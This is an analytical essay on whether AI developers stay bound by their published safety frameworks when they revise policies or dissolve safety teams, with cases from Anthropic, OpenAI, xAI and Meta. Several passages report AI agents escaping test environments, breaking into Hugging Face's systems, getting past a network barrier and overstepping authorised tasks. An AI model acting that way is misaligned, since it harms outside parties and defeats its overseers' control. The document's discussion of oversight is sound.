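Anthropic published a framework voluntarily in 2023, and the simplest explanation for why it had to follow the framework is that it had promised to. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks promises bind because they give other people an assurance those people want. Someone who deliberately gives that assurance must do what they said, unless the other person releases them or they have a special justification.

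It is less clear who receives a promise that a company makes on its website. No one can release Anthropic from such a promise on behalf of the public, in the way that Brown can release Adams from a promise to have lunch. Still, particular people rely on safety frameworks. A researcher may turn down another job because she trusts a developer's framework, and a hospital may choose one model over another for the same reason. Williams and Freund report that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU also used the frameworks as a foundation for their rules. All these people would have reason to complain if a developer stopped testing without telling anyone, though few of them could win damages in court.

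The law on deceptive statements gives people some protection. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which issued the order on Twitter's privacy programme, can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. Suppose a developer states on its website that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. If its testers all leave and it releases an untested model without changing the statement, it is making a false claim. But it could avoid this by deleting the statement instead of testing the model, so the law on deception doesn't protect people from the untested model itself.

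California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* goes further by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that skips a test included in its framework breaks the law even if it misleads nobody. The company also may not make materially false statements about its compliance. Anthropic endorsed the bill and pointed out that it would hold developers to the commitments in their frameworks, with financial penalties.

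However, the framework the public has heard of may differ from the one the state enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and as sometimes going beyond what the law requires. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond those obligations.

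Having two documents makes sense because developers would promise less if they could be fined for breaking any ambitious promise. But it also lets a developer put its strongest commitments in a document it regards as voluntary and its more cautious ones in the document it files to comply with the law. Someone who wants to know whether a developer has to run a particular test needs to check which document the test is in.

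### Dropping a promise and losing the people who keep it

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the American government had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND that describes the security needed to stop the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

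The last reason sounds like the principle that "ought" implies "can", but inability wouldn't have released Anthropic from its pledge, because it could still have chosen not to train or release the model.

Anthropic's stronger argument is that waiting could do harm. If it paused while other developers carried on, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Similarly, the hospital in a blizzard may be safer with untested heaters than with none. But Anthropic's claim depends on a prediction about its competitors, not on a need as plain to everyone as the hospital's, and the company would lose a lot of money by pausing. Williams and Freund largely accept the argument, though they think it should lead Anthropic to push harder for regulation.

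Anthropic has kept part of the pledge. It promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that could replace all its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all competitors with such models had strong safety measures, Anthropic would also delay where necessary to match them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

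Suppose Anthropic had kept the original pledge but lost everyone who tested its models. The pledge would have been harder to keep, but its terms would have stayed the same, whereas the February revision changed them. Without test results, Anthropic couldn't have shown that a powerful new model was safe enough to release with its existing safeguards, so it would have had to find new testers, add stronger safeguards or wait.

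A small change to the story of Adams and Brown shows the same difference. Suppose Adams had said he would come to lunch unless he rang by ten o'clock. He could then have cancelled by ringing at nine. But if he forgot to ring and lost his car keys at eleven, he couldn't claim that losing them counted as cancelling. Anthropic's policy likewise had a procedure for changing it, and losing staff isn't part of that procedure.

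This defence works only if the people relying on a promise know that it has an escape clause. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's pledge always had one, in a footnote. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent ones. Yet many readers thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. A researcher who joined the company because of the pledge may reasonably feel let down, even if she could have read the footnote.

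Williams and Freund still prefer the revision to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either paused, which would have meant falling behind, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models. They would rather it dropped the promise openly than kept one it wouldn't follow. They also report that the old policy gave the company a reason not to find dangerous capabilities when testing, because finding one could force it into a costly pause.

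Because of that problem, a framework should be worded so that an untested model is treated as though it had failed the test, which means a company gains nothing by not testing. The problem does not excuse a company that gets rid of its testers.

### Whether a company can be bound by rules it can rewrite

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler isn't subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any that trouble him, and that someone bound only to himself isn't bound at all. A critic could say the same of an AI developer and its own framework.

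The record partly supports this critic. In a 2024 review listed on its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic had also replaced some of the specified tests, and some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show what it can do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said that a longer interval would prevent rushed testing. That may well be right, but relaxing a deadline after missing it deserves scrutiny, just as it would if a heater company missed an inspection and then halved the number of inspections.

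OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch praises the 2025 framework for clearer thinking about tests and safeguards, but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

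A rule that someone can change still applies until they change it. If a town council repeals its parking rules on Wednesday, a councillor who parked illegally on Tuesday still owes the fine. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. If its testers left in October and it released an untested model in November, rewriting the policy in December would not excuse the release.

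A developer could instead try to rewrite its policy before the release. California's law doesn't forbid this, but the developer must publish any important change to the framework the law requires, with a justification, within 30 days, which could be after the model comes out. The developer can't simply delete testing, because the framework must still describe how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, and the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. But it could replace a thorough test with a weak one, because the law doesn't set a standard for the quality of tests. The EU's AI Act leaves less to the developer, since it requires an evaluation that reflects the state of the art, whatever the company's own framework contains.

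The penalties also affect how much these rules restrain developers. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that California counts as a large developer. If a proper test would delay a release by a month, breaking the rule could easily be cheaper than following it, as with low compensation for a missed inspection. New York originally planned fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut both by 90% when it amended the RAISE Act. A developer may fear bad publicity more than the fine, but only if the public finds out about the violation.

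Because policies are published, a company risks more criticism for rewriting a promise than for quietly ignoring it. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, outsiders could compare the two versions and criticise the change, but they may have nothing to compare when a company loses its testers and keeps publishing the same policy. Anthropic argues that California's law stops developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", which is a fair description of what the law can do, since developers can still abandon them in public.

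A company's reason for rewriting its policy also matters. Anthropic's current policy says the company will try not to lower its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That is a sensible rule for any developer that has lost its testers. People who relied on a test lose nothing if the developer replaces it with a better one, but if the developer drops it because nobody is left to run it, a staffing problem becomes a risk for everybody else.

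Hobbes's argument is strongest against duties that exist only because the company announced them, such as publishing a report every three months instead of every six. It doesn't work against a moral duty like the heater company's, which comes from the danger to other people. A developer can't be accused of breaking its promise to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons if it withdraws that promise with proper notice and a board vote. But if it then releases an untested model that might help someone make such a weapon, the people in danger have the same complaint they would have had before the withdrawal.

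## AI safety teams that were cut, split up or merged

Since 2024 OpenAI has dissolved three teams that worked on safety or on its mission and put the rest of its safety staff under a research executive. According to a report that OpenAI denies, it also disbanded the team that tests its models for catastrophic risks. None of these changes removes OpenAI's duty to run those tests, because the duty has always belonged to the company rather than to its teams. Whether anyone still runs them properly depends on what each team used to do. Closing a team that worked only on long-term research, for example, would leave no current tests for anyone to take over.

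### Two teams that OpenAI dissolved in 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned in May 2024, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI then dissolved the team. By August, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human work. He told Fortune (2024) that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

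The team did research and did not decide whether a model was fit for release, so its closure left no inspection undone. But when OpenAI set the team up in July 2023, it promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem of controlling such systems, over four years. This is a plain duty, like the cafés' inspections, because OpenAI can't meet it by withholding something. The duty also outlasts the team, since other researchers could use the computing power to work on the same problem. Only OpenAI's records of how it has used its computers could show whether they did.

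The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, worked on the effects of AI on society and on how governments might regulate it. OpenAI disbanded it when he left in October 2024. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that the team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist and the rest joined other teams. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he wanted to work on AI policy outside the company and was excited to see OpenAI investing more in its safety culture. A company may make worse decisions without its policy advisers, but it can still test its products.

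### The Mission Alignment team

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, and moved its seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported this, and OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch.

It is harder to say what work stopped, because descriptions of the team differ. Platformer says OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, which sounds like explaining the company's aims to staff and the public. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) cites OpenAI's own description of a team meant to ensure that its systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds much more like checking the product.

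Seven people could not have done all of that for a company of OpenAI's size, so the first description is probably more accurate. If OpenAI had ever held a model back until the team approved it, the company needed to give that task to someone else. Otherwise, the closure may have been a loss, but it left no step undone before a release.

In either case, OpenAI could at first have recalled all seven, as the heater company could recall its inspectors after the split. That became harder in July when, according to Gizmodo, Achiam resigned.

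### Safety joins research

Johannes Heidecke's departure the same month matters more, because his staff did test models. He had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his work included the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that he left after a reorganisation. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader.

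There are no reports that OpenAI stopped any tests because of the merger. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo that WIRED saw. He wrote that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals.

That is a reason to connect the two groups, but it also describes a growing workload. Suppose a company has 20 testers who each work 48 weeks a year, or 960 weeks in total. Each model gets 240 weeks of testing if the company releases four a year, but only 80 if it releases twelve, even though the team is the same size. Better software might make up the difference, but the number of people on a team doesn't show how much testing each model gets. The Financial Times had already reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days, when they had once had months.

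Merging a team also doesn't show that a company wants less of its work. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that OpenAI broke up its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the staff into its research and product groups. OpenAI said it expected this to speed up its work on robots, and it may well have meant the same about safety in July. But safety staff, unlike robot engineers, may have to tell the research department to stop.

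The merger's effect on testing depends largely on what Glaese is responsible for. The US Navy's reactor engineers make their own safety decisions, but other people are responsible for cost and schedule. If OpenAI judges Glaese partly by how soon models are ready, Jain reports to someone with a reason to rush her. If it doesn't, the merger could give safety staff earlier access to models and more influence over their design. It would help to know whether anyone in research can overrule Jain when she thinks a model isn't ready, and whether the board is then told of her view.

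*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) partly answers the second question. It says that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the post doesn't say that either must. Requiring both to see every decision would protect Jain better.

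### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team carried out tests much like the heater company's. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023 to find out whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. He led it until OpenAI moved him to another research job in 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. By the summer of 2026 its head was Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February.

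On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Senior staff in other teams had taken over its subjects, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyber attacks. OpenAI reportedly called this "streamlining" before selling shares to the public. Scandinaro had not left but would now concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves, according to the Italian news agency Adnkronos' account of the same report, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

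OpenAI replied the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. Engadget then apologised for the first version of its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said it now understood that the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as head. Constantin added the denial to her article, admitted she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and left the original text in place. She noted the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report.

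Counting outlets doesn't help to settle this. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same denial, word for word, as the other two outlets. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* and many similar articles all repeat one newspaper's report.

The two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different kinds of risk, and Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't dispute this arrangement. Neither gives the number of people who test models. Engadget's original text mentions "staff cuts", but Constantin says nobody appears to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is over whether these people still make up a team.

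Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team depends partly on what counts as a team. Katherine Ritchie holds that an organised group is a structure of connected roles. On that view, if the three research leaders compare results and answer together for a verdict on each model, there is still a Preparedness team, even without its own head. If each of them just reports to Jain, there are three small teams with the same boss. OpenAI's statement fits both arrangements. It also doesn't mention Scandinaro's old post, which could be vacant or abolished. OpenAI evidently kept such a post after Mądry moved, because Scandinaro later held it.

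OpenAI must run the tests under either account, because its framework binds the company rather than a particular team. Scandinaro no longer has the duty that came with leading the work, but he should speak up if he sees something has been forgotten.

The testers are probably as competent as before, because many of them are probably the same people. The weak point is combining their findings. Constantin wrote that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Suppose the cyber specialists find that a model can break into a well-defended network, and consider this acceptable because the model stays in a sealed test environment. Colleagues on another team find that it often ignores the limits of its task, and consider that acceptable because the task is harmless. Each team could be right about its own results, but together the results mean that the model may leave its test environment and attack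 someone.

OpenAI's models had done this in July, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack came before the reported break-up of the team, so the break-up didn't cause it, but the attack shows why somebody has to see both results. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do that, as long as they have the time and receive the details as well as the conclusions. Jain's time is also needed for all of OpenAI's other safety systems.

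OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing a few facts:

- how many people tested models for these risks in June 2026 and how many did in September;
- which tests it ran on its last model before the change and on its first model after it;
- who writes the combined assessment of each model, and whether that person sees the full results;
- whether anyone now holds Scandinaro's old post.

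None of this would reveal how to build a weapon or copy a model, so OpenAI can't easily plead secrecy.

### What the Astra decisions show

On 1 September, about a month after the reported break-up, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber risk, the first time it had given any model that rating. It released Astra later that week but restricted its most dangerous abilities. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI's November post confirms that the company held that model back to meet its safety standards.

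OpenAI therefore still had somebody running tests. Without tests, it might have guessed that Astra was dangerous, but it could hardly have found that a new version was overstepping its instructions. OpenAI also acted on the results, somewhat to its own disadvantage, which suggests that its managers hadn't decided in advance to release everything.

The testing may still have been worse than before. Suppose both models were dangerous and the chance of catching one didn't depend on catching the other. If the danger is hard to find, careful testers might catch it 90% of the time and a weakened team only 50%. If it is easy to find, the figures might be 99% and 95%.

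| Chance of catching both models | Careful testers | Weakened testers | No testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is hard to find | 81% | 25% | close to 0 |
| Danger is easy to find | 98% | 90% | close to 0 |

Someone may start out thinking that careful and weakened testing are equally likely. After two catches, they should be about 76% confident that the testers are careful if the danger was hard to find, but only 52% confident if it was easy to find.

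Astra's case looks closer to the second row. OpenAI's experimental models had broken into another company, so it didn't take a subtle test to suspect that the next one would be good at cyber attacks. OpenAI was also already warning in August that Astra might be close to the "Critical" level, so people working under Scandinaro in the earlier arrangement probably designed many of the tests and may have run some of them. And catching a cybersecurity risk is no evidence about whether the tests for biological weapons work.

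The incidents that OpenAI failed to prevent are equally hard to interpret. On 20 September a model in training got past a network barrier, after which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's precautions may have become worse, or it may have begun to look harder for incidents and so recorded more of them. To compare the old testers with the new ones, an outsider would need to know how many such incidents happened before July and how many of those OpenAI noticed.

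A fairer comparison would give the old team and the current staff the same task. OpenAI could ask its current staff to retest an older model that the Preparedness team tested in 2025, without showing them the earlier results. If they missed dangers that the old team had found, the testing would have got worse. OpenAI could also secretly train a dangerous skill into a harmless model and see whether anyone notices. The heater company could run a similar test by slipping a heater with a known leak into the sample.

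### A resignation over the whole approach

David Robinson announced in early October that he had resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next without taking enough care, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. A spokesperson answered that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

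Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he thinks this "guarantees periodic failures" and that current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after release. If he is right, the tests were inadequate before OpenAI reorganised the teams, and restoring the old Preparedness team would not be enough.

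After Robinson's departure, OpenAI still has to follow the framework he helped write and produce the safety reports he used to oversee. Outsiders can judge few parts of this work for themselves, but OpenAI publishes its safety reports, so anyone can compare the next few with Robinson's 12 and see whether they describe fewer tests or explain the results less fully.

OpenAI has partly accepted that waiting until release is too late. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from late September, it says that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This would extend the conditional duty, so that a company that didn't assess a model would have to stop training it, not just keep it off the market. The July attack shows why keeping a model off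 the market isn't enough, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. OpenAI says it is still working towards full "safety cases", the detailed arguments that other dangerous industries use.

### What outsiders can check

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would place assessors inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its trained models behave as intended.

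Transluce's task comes closest to checking whether OpenAI tests its models well enough. But this first round concentrates on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers want, while the Preparedness team mostly measured dangerous capabilities. Even if all four assessments go perfectly, they might not show whether those measurements are as good as they were in June.

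The assessors also work under restrictions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

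If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suppose an engineer knows that OpenAI has quietly dropped a test the Preparedness team used to run. On Stephanie Collins's account, the engineer has a duty to use her position to get the test restored, and telling an assessor would be an obvious way to do it. But she may hesitate if her managers will hear about it first.

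Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but argues that the programme doesn't keep this promise. That seems right, since most employees can talk to their colleagues without asking permission. When a chief executive publicly says what his company will do, the company has promised it, so OpenAI would still owe evaluators this access if Altman left.

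California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on the day the company announced the programme, and the court may eventually learn more than the assessors. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants, with places for up to 100 others whom the state might identify later. It doesn't name Heidecke, Scandinaro or any other member of staff. The state treats the duty to test the models safely as OpenAI's, regardless of which staff ran the tests.

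The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

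The complaint also says that OpenAI answered the state's demands for information mostly with blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask a judge to order the company to hand over more, which might include staff lists, test schedules and the memos about the July reorganisation. Those records would do much more to settle the Preparedness dispute than further statements from the company.

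### xAI and safety as everybody's job

Several prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI around the beginning of 2026, some of them with warnings about safety. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* mentions Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards. His resignation left Anthropic with a post to fill. In February 2026, former employees told The Verge that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, no longer had a functioning safety team. Musk replied on X, his social network, that safety is everyone's job.

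In his reply, Musk argues that xAI can do without a safety team, and he doesn't deny that the team had gone. His argument has some merit. NASA's safety offices said almost nothing during Columbia's last flight, and Boeing was right in principle that building an aircraft correctly is better than having a second person look for mistakes. Collins would also agree that everybody at xAI has a duty to use their role to help the company meet its own duties.

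But on her account, members must first make sure that somebody fills each role the job needs. Testing whether a model could help to make a biological weapon takes specialists with time set aside for it. Engineers who care about safety but work on other things, such as the model's speed, may each reasonably assume that a colleague is running that test when nobody is.

xAI owes the tests for the same reason as any other developer, which is that it offers the public a model that could be dangerous. It is much less clear whether anyone carries them out. The former employees may have had grievances and may not have known about everything the company did, while Musk had an obvious interest in defending it. The claim and the reply are even compatible, because a company without a safety team could have given the tests to particular people elsewhere. xAI could clear this up by naming the person who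 decides whether a model has passed, and by publishing results with dates that show the tests came before the release. An example of a release that this person had delayed would be more convincing still. Until there is evidence of that kind, outsiders have no good reason to think that xAI has an adequate substitute for the team.

### Meta's risk reviewers

Meta replaced much of its human risk review with software. Its reviewers used to check new features and product changes for risks such as privacy breaches and harm to children, and a change was supposed to wait for their verdict. These risks fall outside OpenAI's framework, which covers catastrophic ones. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews. In October Meta cut jobs in the department responsible for them. The company said that it was automating only low-risk decisions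 and that people would still handle new and complicated ones.

Leaving low-risk changes to software could be sensible, but it depends on who or what decides that a change is low-risk. Suppose that Meta makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 20 are harmful, and that human reviewers catch 90% of the harmful changes they see while the software catches half. If people reviewed everything, they would catch 18. If people reviewed only 100 changes and the software reviewed the rest, together they would catch about 16 if 16 of the harmful changes were sent to people, but only about 13 if 8 were.

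According to NPR, the product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. The software's decision therefore depends on facts supplied by the people who want to launch the change. Meta could reduce this risk by having reviewers check a random sample of the changes the software approved.

In privacy, the duty clearly belongs to the company. A 2019 Federal Trade Commission order requires Meta to review each new or modified product for privacy risks before launch. Meta must do these reviews however many reviewers it employs, just as Twitter still had to do its own after its privacy staff resigned. An outside assessor must also examine Meta's privacy programme every two years, relying mainly on the assessor's own fact-finding and tests, not on what Meta's managers say. Apollo has no such protection when an OpenAI employee tells it something it can't verify independently.

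The order doesn't cover Meta's other reviews, such as those for harm to children, so outsiders know much less about whether the software is an adequate substitute in those reviews. Meta could test this by running the software on a few hundred old changes whose effects are now known, including some that its reviewers had stopped.
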